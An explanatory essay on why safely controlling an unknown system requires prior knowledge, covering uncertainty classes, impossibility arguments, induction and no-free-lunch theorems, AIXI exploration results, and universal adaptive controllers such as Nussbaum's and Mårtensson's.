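# Why safe control of an unknown system needs prior knowledge, and how modelling assumptions are justified

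## Systems, controllers and what it means to know something in advance

Control theory is the study of how to make a system behave as intended by measuring it and adjusting its inputs. A thermostat does this for a room, and an autopilot does it for an aircraft. Classical design starts from equations for the system, but engineers often know those equations only in part. A delivery drone may take off with a parcel of unknown weight, and a walking robot may step onto ground that nobody has surveyed. Over the last decade, many researchers have tried to fill such gaps with data. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) count 182 papers since 2016 in sessions on the subject at one yearly conference.

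Safety makes this harder because of timing. Data from a run arrive after the controller has begun to act, whereas a constraint such as "do not hit the wall" applies from the first action onwards. The first action therefore has to rest on something else, and that something is prior knowledge. (Records of earlier runs count as prior knowledge too, though somebody had to get through those runs safely.)

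### The system and its controller

Most of the work treats time as a sequence of steps and describes the system by a rule for the next state:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the action, wₖ is an external disturbance, and the function f, called the dynamics, describes the physics that turns the current state and action into the next state. When a controller is used on an unknown system, f is unknown.

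A cart moves along a straight track with a wall at position P. Its state is its position p and velocity v, and the action is the force u from its motor. With steps of a tenth of a second and a mass m, the next position is p + 0.1v and the next velocity is v + 0.1u/m + w, where w is the combined effect of disturbances such as draughts, a slight slope in the track or a sticky wheel. The constraint is p ≤ P. Robotics researchers test their methods on a similar system, the cart-pole, in which the cart must also balance a hinged pole while staying between two limits.

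A controller is a rule that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal, it is usually called a "policy". In *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, the mathematician Lei Guo defines a feedback law as any sequence of functions uₜ = hₜ(y₀, y₁, …, yₜ), where uₜ is the action and the y's are the outputs observed so far. This broad definition includes learning agents, because even an algorithm that retrains a neural network between steps computes each action from the history. Any limit Guo proves for all feedback laws is therefore also a limit on learning. The definition doesn't quite cover agents that explore at random, since his functions are deterministic.

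### Safe, probably safe and merely stable

A controller is safe if the state satisfies the constraints at every step, including while the controller is still learning. A state can satisfy the constraints now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the cart has a mass of 4 kg, brakes with a force of at most 8 newtons, and is one metre from the wall, moving towards it at 3 metres per second. Its maximum deceleration is 2 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 2.25 metres to stop, and no controller can prevent a collision.

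What a designer needs, then, is a set of states from which the constraints can hold for ever. The technical name is a control invariant set: from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the next state in it too. For the cart, disturbances aside, it contains the states moving towards the wall with

p + v²/2a ≤ P, where a = 8/m.

The mass appears in this formula. An engineer may know where the wall is to the millimetre but not which states are safe, because that depends on the dynamics.

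Much published work guarantees less than this. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey that spans control theory and reinforcement learning, distinguishes three levels of safety. At the strictest level, the constraints hold at all times. At the next, each constraint holds with at least a chosen probability. At the lowest, the design only encourages the system to satisfy the constraints, for instance by adding a penalty for violations to the cost the controller minimises, or by capping the expected total of violations over a run.

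At the probabilistic level, guaranteeing compliance with a given probability at each step is weaker than guaranteeing it with the same probability over a whole run. If violations at different steps were independent, a 99.9 per cent chance of compliance at each step would give the cart only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps, or a hundred seconds, without a violation. A cap on an expected total is weaker still, because the average can be low even if disasters occasionally happen.

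Stability is different from safety. Guo counts a system as stabilised if some feedback law keeps the mean square of its output bounded for every starting value, however large the bound. A cart that swings ten kilometres either way forever meets that definition, even if the wall is within that range. If the constraints bound the state in every direction, a safe system is also bounded, but a bounded system need not be safe. Brunke and colleagues list stability among their safety constraints, while Schoellig and colleagues use "stability" for convergence towards a resting point and "safety" for satisfying constraints over time. The second usage is better for a controller that must never hit the wall.

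### Information before and after the start

Guo sorts what can be unknown about a system into internal uncertainty, which concerns its structure (f), and external uncertainty, which concerns the disturbances (w). He sorts information by when it becomes available. A priori information is what the designer has before control begins. Posteriori information is what the system's own behaviour reveals once control is under way, and it is this second kind that allows feedback to reduce the effect of uncertainty. How far a priori information about structure extends what feedback can achieve was already one of the questions in Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*

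The two kinds of information combine in the uncertainty class, the set of all systems still possible at a given moment. Write F₀ for the set of dynamics that prior knowledge allows and W for the set of disturbances that it allows. After k steps the class is

Fₖ = { f in F₀ : xⱼ₊₁ − f(xⱼ, uⱼ) is in W for every j < k }.

A candidate system stays in the class if it could have produced everything observed so far under permitted disturbances, and is discarded otherwise. A safe controller has to choose an action that is acceptable for every system left in the class, since any of them may be the real one.

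Suppose the designer knows only that the cart weighs between 1 and 4 kg. At 3 metres per second, the controller must leave 2.25 metres for braking, even if the cart actually weighs 1 kg and needs only 0.56 metres. If a few gentle pushes far from the wall then show that the cart weighs at most 2 kg, the margin falls to about 1.1 metres and the cart may go closer to the wall. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the same logic in a far more general setting. The agent starts in a known safe set, which can grow as measurements narrow the set of possible dynamics.

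The definition of Fₖ includes F₀ and W, so interpreting the data always depends on prior knowledge, however much data there is. If a gust stronger than W allows happens to help one of the gentle pushes, a heavy cart will respond like a light one. The calculation will then discard the true mass, and the controller will brake too late despite having been certified safe.

A small experiment by Schoellig and colleagues shows the same dependence in statistical learning. They gave two learning methods noisy measurements of a wavy terrain profile, a cosine curve, with a gap in the middle, and compared the predictions across the gap. A regression built from periodic functions of the right form predicted the missing stretch accurately. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction and assumes less about the shape, gave appropriately wider error bands there.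 With the wrong functions or badly chosen settings, the predictions were inaccurate and the error bands could also be too narrow. The example is tiny and was chosen to make this point, but the mechanism is general, because a gap contains no data that could correct a wrong assumption.

### From full equations to nothing

Prior knowledge comes in very different strengths. Roughly in order, from most to least:

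- Full equations. The designer knows f, and only the disturbances remain uncertain. Guo calls design on this basis traditional feedback.
- Equations with unknown parameters. The cart's law of motion is certain and its mass is not. This is the home of adaptive control, which adjusts the controller as the parameter estimates change. Brunke and colleagues point out that it needs the form of the equations in advance, and that the estimates need not converge to the true values.
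- An approximate model with an error bound. The true system lies somewhere in what Guo calls a "ball" around the engineer's model. Robust control looks for a single controller that works for everything in the ball, at the price of caution when the ball is large.
- A bare smoothness bound. There are no equations, only a Lipschitz constant: a number L such that |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for any two inputs a and b, so that f cannot change faster than L per unit change of input. It usually comes with a disturbance bound, a number that the size of wₖ never exceeds.
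- Nothing about the dynamics. Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns which actions pay without building a model of the system, needs a reward function and a list of what counts as a state and an action, and little else.

The order is only rough, because the size of the class matters as much as its form. Newton's law with a mass that could be any positive number is a parametric model, but it gives no stopping distance, so a crude model with a tight error bound can be more useful.

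Methods that claim to start from nothing can still depend on prior knowledge. Researchers often write the dynamics as a known part plus a part to be learned, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the known part can be zero when nothing is known about the system. The learned part still contains assumptions, such as the choice of basis functions or the noise model. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) similarly assumes no prior model of the dynamics or the safety function, but it offers provable safety for "broad classes" of systems, and knowing that a system belongs to such a class is prior knowledge.

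Brunke and colleagues call the ability to guarantee safe control "inevitably dependent on the amount of prior knowledge available", along with the type of uncertainty, and their grouping of the field supports this. One family of methods starts from a model of the robot and uses data to improve its uncertain part. These methods typically reach the hard or the probabilistic level of safety. A second family, safety-minded reinforcement learning, usually has no model in advance and often no description of the constraints, and it encourages safety without guaranteeing it. A third takes a learned controller designed without regard to safety and certifies or corrects its output, for example by handing over to a trusted backup controller. This family uses a prior model and also typically reaches the hard or the probabilistic level.

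The survey includes a demonstration from each family, all in simulation:

- For a small quadrotor, the authors deliberately supplied a prior model with a mass and moment of inertia 50 per cent too high. A standard planner that trusted this model soon broke its position limit. One that corrected the model with 800 recorded samples, and kept a margin for the remaining uncertainty, stayed inside.
- On the cart-pole, with limits on the cart's position, two safety-minded variants of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had substantially fewer violations than the plain version. Each had trained on more than nine hours of simulated time.
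- A model-based filter kept a mediocre learned cart-pole controller within limits that the same controller broke without it.

These runs are not meant to rank the approaches, and a handful of simulations could not do so anyway. But in the first run, the prior model was badly wrong and still useful, given data to correct it and an allowance for error.

Five years later, a tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues tabulates the field again and lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". The two surveys share authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first. A survey of existing methods also cannot show that a guarantee without prior knowledge is impossible, because that takes an argument about all possible controllers. In one of the tutorial's examples, a model-free agent learns the cart-pole task and respects the cart's position limits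 throughout training, with a safety filter checking its actions. The filter depends on prior knowledge, because its general form contains f.

### What the controller uses and what only the proof uses

In a safety argument, an assumption may be an input the controller needs, or it may appear only in the proof that the controller works.

Guo's survey gives an example of assumptions that the proof uses but the controller does not. The system is yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁ with f unknown, and the task is to keep the output bounded. At each step the controller finds the past output closest to the present one and subtracts the action taken then from the output that followed. It uses the result as its estimate of f at the present output, cancels it, and aims for the midpoint of the range of outputs seen so far, or for a chosen target value if the closest past output is very close. The rule uses neither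 the slope bound L nor the noise bound. Guo's theorem nevertheless requires the noise to be bounded and L to lie below a critical value, and above that value no feedback law works for the whole class of possible f.

Brunke and colleagues describe a method in which a reinforcement learning agent explores while keeping the system stable with high probability. The method requires known Lipschitz constants for both the modelled and the unmodelled parts of the dynamics. Tube-based predictive control similarly depends on an assumed bound on model error and disturbance. It plans with an approximate model and keeps the plan inside the constraints by a margin calculated from that bound.

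The practical difference shows when the assumption is false. If a number that the controller uses is set too high, the controller becomes overly cautious and may be unable to certify any action; if it is set too low, the controller can certify unsafe actions. An assumption that only the proof uses has no effect on the controller's actions. Guo's controller does the same thing whatever anyone believes about L, and the assumption affects only whether there are grounds to expect a bounded output. The person deciding whether to switch on such a controller therefore still needs prior knowledge.

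Guo's result is also about stabilisation, where early mistakes are acceptable as long as the output stays bounded. Hard constraints leave less room for error. To certify an action in advance, a controller has to check the worst outcome over the whole uncertainty class, so it needs an explicit description of that class. In practice, the description is a number like L or a disturbance bound. The controller needs this number before the robot operates, but Brunke and colleagues list both L and disturbance bounds among the assumptions that are difficult to verify by then.

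## The argument that no information means no guarantee

If the designer knows nothing at all, the uncertainty class contains every conceivable system, and no action is safe in all of them. In steps:

1. Safety covers every step, including the first.
2. Before the first step, the designer knows that an action is safe only if it is safe in every system in the uncertainty class.
3. With no information, the class contains, for every action, some system in which that action breaks a constraint.
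4. So the designer does not know of any first action that is safe.

The conclusion follows from the three lines above it, and researchers in the field mostly treat it as too obvious to need defending. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, state it in a sentence that begins with "Obviously". Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". A controller that picks its first action blindly may well stay safe, but the designer cannot know this beforehand and so cannot guarantee it.

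Ahmadi and colleagues also give the argument a precise form. In their setting an experimenter chooses where to start an unknown system xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), lets it run for T steps, and then chooses again. For each candidate f there is a set S(f) of starting states from which the system stays inside the safety region for all T steps. The experimenter may use only the states that lie in this set for every candidate still in the uncertainty class Fₖ:

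Sₖ = ⋂ { S(f) : f in Fₖ }

This intersection can only shrink as systems are added to the class, and only grow as data rule them out. If the class contains all functions, the intersection is empty, because for any starting state some function immediately takes the system out of the region. Some prior knowledge may still not be enough. For linear systems with n state variables and prior knowledge in the form of linear inequalities on the unknown coefficients, their algorithm either identifies the system from at most n safe one-step runs or proves that no safe procedure can identify it.

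### A one-line system

Take a system with a single number as its state, and suppose the designer knows everything about it except one coefficient:

next state = a·x + u

The state must stay between −1 and 1. It is now 0.5, and there is no noise. If a can be any number, no action u is guaranteed to keep the state within these limits, because for every u, the value a = 4 − 2u would send it to 2. For example, if u = 0, this happens when a = 4.

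Now suppose the designer knows that a lies between 0.8 and 1.6, so 0.5a lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Staying at or below 1 in the worst case requires 0.8 + u ≤ 1, so u can be at most 0.2. Staying at or above −1 requires 0.4 + u ≥ −1, so u must be at least −1.4. Every action from −1.4 to 0.2 is therefore safe in every system the designer considers possible.

The controller learns a after one step. If it chooses u = 0 and the state moves from 0.5 to 0.6, then a = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the controller knows exactly where each later action leads. It needed the assumption that a lies between 0.8 and 1.6 only for the first step, but nothing else could have guaranteed that step was safe.

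A one-step safe action exists at state x whenever the width of the interval for a, multiplied by |x|, is at most 2, regardless of the size of a. If a is known to lie between 100 and 101, the system is highly unstable, yet at x = 0.5 any action from −51 to −49.5 is safe, provided the motor can deliver it. No safe action exists at that state if a is known only to lie between −10 and 10.

The argument has one exception, at x = 0. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies the noisy system a·x + b·u + w with both coefficients unknown, and states that without prior knowledge no first action is guaranteed safe for every a and b. But the system starts at zero, where the action u = 0 gives an expected next position of zero whatever a and b are. Strictly speaking, the claim holds only from the second action on, once noise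 has pushed the state off zero. The safe first action exists only because the designer knows that the system is linear with no constant term, which is prior knowledge that is easy to overlook. For an arbitrary f, the value at zero could be anything. The paper goes on to assume known intervals for a and b, and a known controller that keeps the system within its limits at the start.

### Why data alone do not fill the gap

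One might still hope that the problem is confined to the first few steps. If the controller keeps the system safe through them by luck, it will then have data to use.

In the example, one observation was enough because the designer knew that the law was a straight line through the origin. Suppose instead that the next state is f(x) + u, where f could be any function. The controller applies u = 0 at state 0.5 and the state moves to 0.6. It then applies u = −0.32 and the state moves to 0.4. It has learned that f(0.5) = 0.6 and f(0.6) = 0.72. Here are two functions that fit:

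f₁(x) = 1.2x

f₂(x) = 1.2x + 200(x − 0.5)(x − 0.6)

The extra term in f₂ is zero at both visited states, so the two functions agree on all the data. At the current state, 0.4, f₁ gives 0.48 and f₂ gives 4.48. If f₁ is the true function, the safe actions run from −1.48 to 0.52, and if f₂ is, from −5.48 to −3.48. These ranges don't overlap, so no action is safe under both.

More data of the same kind would not help. For any finite list of visited states, the product of the terms (x − xⱼ) is zero at those states and nowhere else, and the designer's imaginary opponent can multiply it by any number, however large. Knowing that the true function is smooth is not enough either, because f₂ is a polynomial and therefore smooth. A numerical limit on how fast f changes does help. If the designer knows that f never changes faster than 2 per unit of x, then f(0.4) must lie within 0.2 of f(0.5), which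 puts it between 0.4 and 0.8. That rules out f₂, and the actions from −1.4 to 0.2 are safe again.

Even without a slope bound, the data give the controller the values of f at the states it has visited. If it could get back to 0.5, it could repeat what it did there. But this too assumes something, that f stays the same over time, and noise makes exact returns unlikely. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that in the real world an agent never sees exactly the same state twice. They therefore assume that knowledge carries over between similar states and becomes less reliable as the states grow less alike.

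David Hume raised this difficulty in 1739. He accepted that people infer the unobserved from the observed, but asked what entitles them to do so. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his dilemma: an argument supporting such inferences must be either demonstrative or probable, but a demonstrative argument yields the wrong kind of conclusion and a probable one is circular. In the controller's case, logic alone cannot rule out f₂, because f₂ involves no contradiction. Appealing to past systems that behaved more like f₁ only makes another inference from observed cases to an unobserved one.

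Machine learning has its own version of this argument in the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning, based on earlier days, whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

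Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nothing justifies averaging over all histories with equal weight, and that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. This is a good objection to the claim that all learning methods are equally good, but it doesn't apply to the argument about safety. That argument involves no averaging, because an action can't be certified as safe if it is unsafe for even one system in the class.

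Their positive account fits safe control rather well. They accept that any method which takes in only data must have a built-in bias. But they point out that many standard methods also take in a model that the user chooses, and that theory can justify such a method relative to the model. Similarly, a certifying controller takes in the data and the initial class F₀, and its guarantee holds relative to F₀. An engineer therefore doesn't have to solve Hume's problem of induction in general, but still has the difficult task of finding a reason to believe a particular slope bound for a particular machine.

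### Doing nothing, and failures that are not final

The premise that every action is unsafe in some system holds even for doing nothing. In the scalar example, zero was as unsafe as any other action, and doing nothing is also unsafe for a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air or a cart already rolling towards a wall. Doing nothing is safe for a cart at rest on a level track, but the designer knows this because they know that the track is level and that carts at rest stay put. Knowing that a default action is safe is therefore prior knowledge about a single action. This is often the easiest kind of prior knowledge to get, though the default may teach the controller little. For example, if the scalar system is at zero and the controller keeps choosing zero, the controller never learns a.

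*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) covers a related problem, in which agents can abstain and a single action may be arbitrarily harmful. It contains two impossibility results about the need for caution and its limits, and an algorithm that uses caution to learn when the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

Another objection is that requiring safety at every step is too strict, because many failures are not permanent. A cart-pole that falls over in a laboratory can be picked up again. If every failure is like this, a learner can simply try things, and Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes so. Some of it assumes that the agent periodically returns to its starting state, and some that every state can be reached from every other. The argument does not apply where these assumptions hold. But that no failure is permanent is a substantial claim about the system,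 and someone has to know it is true before the first action.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent without prior knowledge can't guarantee even a good total reward in the long run. In one environment, action A gives a reward of 1 every round, while action B moves the agent permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no basis for choosing its first action, and one wrong choice loses it all later reward. Every algorithm therefore does badly in at least one of the two environments, where its shortfall against the best policy grows in proportion to the length of the run. An agent that tosses a coin for its first action still loses all later reward half the time in either environment.

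The example also shows that the argument can apply even when the designer knows the states, the rewards and the whole structure of the problem, and lacks only one bit of information. The argument depends on whether the remaining candidates disagree about which actions are disastrous.

Kosoy still considers safe learning possible. She argues that for any task a person can do, the prior knowledge already exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Her agent gets it by delegating doubtful actions to an advisor. Plaut and colleagues' agent likewise asks a mentor for help. They write that it begins with no prior knowledge, but they mean knowledge of the environment, since it still has a mentor worth copying and the assumption about similar states. Methods without outside help must assume more at the outset. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes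 two algorithms that satisfy initially unknown safety constraints. Both assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy, periodically returns to the start and observes how unsafe each action is.

### Replacing the worst case with a probability

The argument also requires that an action be safe in every remaining system. Taken literally, this is too strict even for a fully known system. Schiffer and Janson point out that Gaussian noise can produce a disturbance of any size, so no controller can keep the state inside fixed limits with certainty, even when a and b are known exactly. The requirement should therefore be that each system in the class stays within its limits with high probability. A designer who knows nothing about a still can't meet this weaker requirement, because for any action at x = 0.5, some value of a puts the expected next state so far outside the limits that noise will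 almost never bring it back.

A bolder reply is to assign probabilities to the possible systems. An engineer who cannot rule out a = 4 − 2u may still think it very unlikely and accept an action that is probably safe.

In the scalar example, whatever u the controller picks, the values of a that keep the next state within bounds form an interval of width 4, from −2 − 2u to 2 − 2u. Suppose a is equally likely to lie anywhere between −M and M, with M at least 2. The best achievable chance of safety is then 4/(2M), or 2/M. The first action is about 95 per cent safe with M = 2.1, 50 per cent safe with M = 4, and 0.1 per cent safe with M = 2,000. As M grows without limit, the chance goes to zero. The 95 per cent figure therefore depends on the designer's choice of M before there are any data, and M is prior knowledge, just as the interval from 0.8 to 1.6 was.

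A more sophisticated version appeals to simplicity. The function f₂ looks contrived, with its 200 and its roots placed exactly at the points the controller sampled. Most engineers would bet on f₁ and would usually be right, but they would be relying on an assumption about which systems one tends to meet. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes this kind of assumption explicit. It says one can prove that inductive learning works if one adopts Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits, and assumes some general bias towards structured environments.

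The most ambitious attempt to use simplicity in place of knowledge about the particular system is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior weight, updates the weights from observations by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Such a weighting is called a universal prior. Because it excludes no computable environment, it might seem to require almost no prior knowledge.

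Choosing a universal prior is still an assumption, because there are many universal priors and they lead to very different behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how to construct a "dogmatic" one from any computable policy π. The construction uses an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior puts a large share of its weight on this environment and spreads the rest as before. It is still a universal prior, but an AIXI agent that uses it will follow π unless it expects very little reward from doing so. Following π never corrects the agent's belief that deviation will be punished. As in the two-functions construction, both possibilities fit the agent's observations equally well, so the belief keeps its initial probability.

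Guarantees that rest on such priors have the same dependence. The safety result in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), for example, includes the prior weight of the true environment as a factor. A designer can raise that weight by letting a mentor choose the first N actions and using the agent's resulting beliefs as its new prior, but this relies on the mentor to take those early steps safely.

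Priors can still be useful. A company with records of a thousand similar carts can fit a distribution to their masses, and that distribution may be far more useful than a worst-case interval widened to include one unusual cart. But the probabilistic reply still depends on prior knowledge, in the form of a distribution instead of a set, and anyone who relies on the resulting probability has to say where the distribution came from.

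### Agents that must try everything

AIXI can settle into poor behaviour for ever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a known way to prevent this, which is to add exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, where the agent repeatedly draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works out the harm that this much exploration can do to the agent.

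The theorem is about agents that are "asymptotically optimal". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to the same range. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from its current situation. This is a modest demand, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as it can from there.

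The theorem also requires the true environment to be computable and to satisfy what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward from then on. Given these conditions, they prove that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to the agent.

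An event remains accessible if there is a recognisable kind of situation that recurs forever and a computable policy that, when followed for k steps from that situation, would cause the event with probability greater than ε, where k and ε > 0 are fixed. If no such combination exists, the event is inaccessible, and the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity to cause it.

The proof runs as follows:

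- Suppose the agent tries some behaviour in a recurring situation only n times and then never again.
- Consider a second environment, identical to the true one until try number n + 1, after which it pays maximal reward for ever. It is computable, and everything the agent has seen or will see fits it perfectly.
- In that second environment the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 while earning a value that stays short of it, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption that it is optimal everywhere.
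- So the agent tries every computable behaviour infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
- If one of these behaviours causes the event with probability at least ε each time, the chance that the event has not happened after N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero.

Like f₂ earlier, the second environment agrees with all the data and differs at the next step, but the difference is now a hidden paradise instead of a hidden danger. An agent that refuses to assume away either possibility cannot rule it out from its own history.

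When the event is "the agent is destroyed", the theorem implies that either the agent is destroyed or destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent acting in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, must have lost a great deal of ability if it can no longer destroy itself. They grant that this doesn't apply to a chess program. In a comment under *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a forum post in which Cohen introduced the paper, Rohin Shah argues that destruction seems unlikely to become physically impossible, so one should expect the agent to be destroyed eventually.

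That may be a sensible bet, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. An event can become inaccessible in the technical sense while remaining physically possible, for instance if the agent's chance of causing it keeps shrinking and eventually falls below any fixed ε. The agent might also reach safety first. If it has recurring opportunities to lock itself into a protected state where it keeps working for a moderate reward, the theorem applies to that event too. Whichever happens first, protection or destruction, prevents the other, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will be. The theorem also sets no time limit, so "eventually" could mean long after any machine would have stopped working. The word "incapacitation" seems fair for an aircraft autopilot, since an autopilot able to fly a plane can almost certainly also crash it, but that is an extra premise about aeroplanes.

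The theorem doesn't cover agents that aren't asymptotically optimal, such as AIXI. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second either gives 0 for ever or switches from 0 to 1 at some unknown time, and the agent assigns each possibility a prior probability of ½. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the reward stays at 0 for ever rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the ½ from the first action, so the agent never explores again.

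Whether such an agent avoids destruction depends on its prior. When a commenter asked why the paper did not recommend Bayesian agents, Cohen answered that little can be said in general about how much one will explore, because "it all depends on its prior". Another commenter objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they don't need to try everything. Cohen replied that they are pretty sure of it, but that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The objection is sound as far as it goes. A designer who rules out environments where physics changes overnight has shrunk the uncertainty class, and the proof no longer applies because it needs those environments. Shah describes exploring in this restricted way himself. He tries foods without knowing whether he will like them, but only when he is already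 confident that they won't poison him.

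## Controllers that stabilise almost any linear system, and why they are not safe

In the 1980s control theorists built controllers that need very little prior knowledge of the system. The most extreme of them stabilises practically any linear system without the designer supplying a single number that describes it. The theorems are correct, but they do not refute this argument, because they guarantee only long-run behaviour and the state can move very far before it settles.

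### Four things a designer once had to know

Until the early 1980s, adaptive control normally assumed four facts about a linear system with one input and one output. Mårtensson (1985), in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, lists these "classical" assumptions:

- The designer knows the order of the system, which is the number of its state variables (two for the cart).
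- The system is minimum phase. Roughly, if a controller holds the output at zero, everything inside the system dies away too. Without this property the output can look perfect while some internal variable grows without limit.
- The designer knows the relative degree, which is how many times one must differentiate the output before the action appears. The motor's force changes the cart's velocity directly and its position only through the velocity, so the relative degree is 1 if the output is velocity and 2 if it is position.
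- The designer knows the sign of the gain, meaning whether a positive action pushes the output up or down. Someone who has wired the motor backwards has this one wrong.

The sign looks indispensable. Take the simplest possible case, in continuous time, where ẏ stands for the rate of change of the output y:

ẏ = ay + qu

Suppose the system is ẏ = ay + qu, where a and q are unknown and q is not zero. A controller that applies u = Ky gives ẏ = (a + qK)y, so the output dies away only if a + qK is negative. A large enough negative K achieves this if q is positive but makes the output grow without bound if q is negative, so no fixed K is guaranteed to work for both signs.

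In 1983 Stephen Morse conjectured that no controller with a single internal variable could stabilise every system of this form. Roger Nussbaum then found one that can (Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters, 1987).

### A gain that keeps changing sign

The trick is easiest to follow in a later variant, which Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, use as an example. The controller has one internal variable, z, and two rules:

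u = z² cos(z) · y

ż = y²

It works like this:

1. The variable z never decreases, and it keeps rising as long as the output is not zero.
2. As z rises, the gain z² cos(z) swings between positive and negative, and each swing is larger than the last.
3. When the gain has the right sign and is large enough, the output shrinks. When it has the wrong sign the output grows, which also makes z rise faster and leave the bad stretch sooner.
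4. Eventually a good stretch is long enough to bring the output to zero before z leaves it. Then z stops, and the gain stays where it is.

The last step needs a proof, and there is a short one. Dividing the rate of change of y² by the rate of change of z gives d(y²)/dz = 2(a + qz² cos z). Starting from z = 0 and y = y₀, this integrates to

y² = y₀² + 2az + 2q(z² sin z + 2z cos z − 2 sin z).

The term z² sin z outgrows all the others and alternates in sign, so for either sign of q the right-hand side would become negative at some finite z. A square can't be negative, so z never gets past the first point where the right-hand side reaches zero, and at that point the output is zero.

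The formula also gives the peak output, which for a = 1 and a starting output of 5 is about 5.4 if q = 1 and about 8.7 if q = −1. These peaks are fairly mild, so not knowing the sign need not by itself be disastrous for a system this simple. But the peak depends on a and q, which the designer doesn't know, so nobody could have guaranteed beforehand that the output would stay below 10.

### Searching through every controller

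Within two years other researchers had extended the idea to minimum-phase systems of any finite order with a low relative degree. Mårtensson then removed both the minimum-phase and relative-degree conditions. His theorem requires knowing only a whole number, l, such that some fixed linear controller with l internal variables would stabilise the system, without knowing which controller that is. He adds that knowing l is also necessary for continuous-time systems and a controller of fixed structure.

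He first removes the controller's internal variables by attaching l integrators to the system and treating them as part of it. A controller for the enlarged system is then just a matrix of numbers, K, that turns measurements into actions, and the problem is to find a K that works. Small changes to K change the behaviour of the closed loop only slightly, so every K that works has a neighbourhood of others that also work.

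The controller therefore moves K along a dense path, meaning one that eventually comes arbitrarily close to every possible matrix. Mårtensson builds such a path by changing several angles at rates whose ratios are irrational, like a line that winds around a doughnut forever without closing, while the overall size of K rises and falls. K's position on the path depends on a running total of the squared measurements and actions. While the system has not settled, this total keeps growing and the search moves on.

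The search stops because the controller eventually enters a good region that it cannot cross. Suppose instead that the search never stopped. The path would then cross good regions infinitely often, and infinitely many of these crossings would have at least some fixed length δ. Inside a good region the state shrinks exponentially, so the running total can rise by at most an amount proportional to the squared size of the state on entry. The position on the path is a very slowly growing function of the total, so late in the search this rise moves the position by less than δ/2. The controller therefore cannot leave the region, which contradicts the assumption, so the state goes to zero and K settles.

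If even l is unknown, the controller can search over that too. It switches between different numbers of internal variables, returning to each number again and again and holding it for longer and longer stretches. The proof still holds. The remaining assumptions are that the system is linear with finitely many state variables, that it doesn't change over time, that the actions can influence every part of the state and the measurements reveal every part of it, and that there are no disturbances.

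Mårtensson calls his regulator "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and says that its value lies in proving that such a regulator can exist.

### A peak of 300,000

Fu and Barmish show how useless a controller of Mårtensson's type can be. They simulated one on the one-variable system above with a = 1 and q = −1, starting from an output of 1. The output returned to zero, as the theorem requires, but first peaked at 300,000. If the output were a cart's distance from its mark in millimetres, the cart would have started one millimetre away and reached 300 metres before returning.

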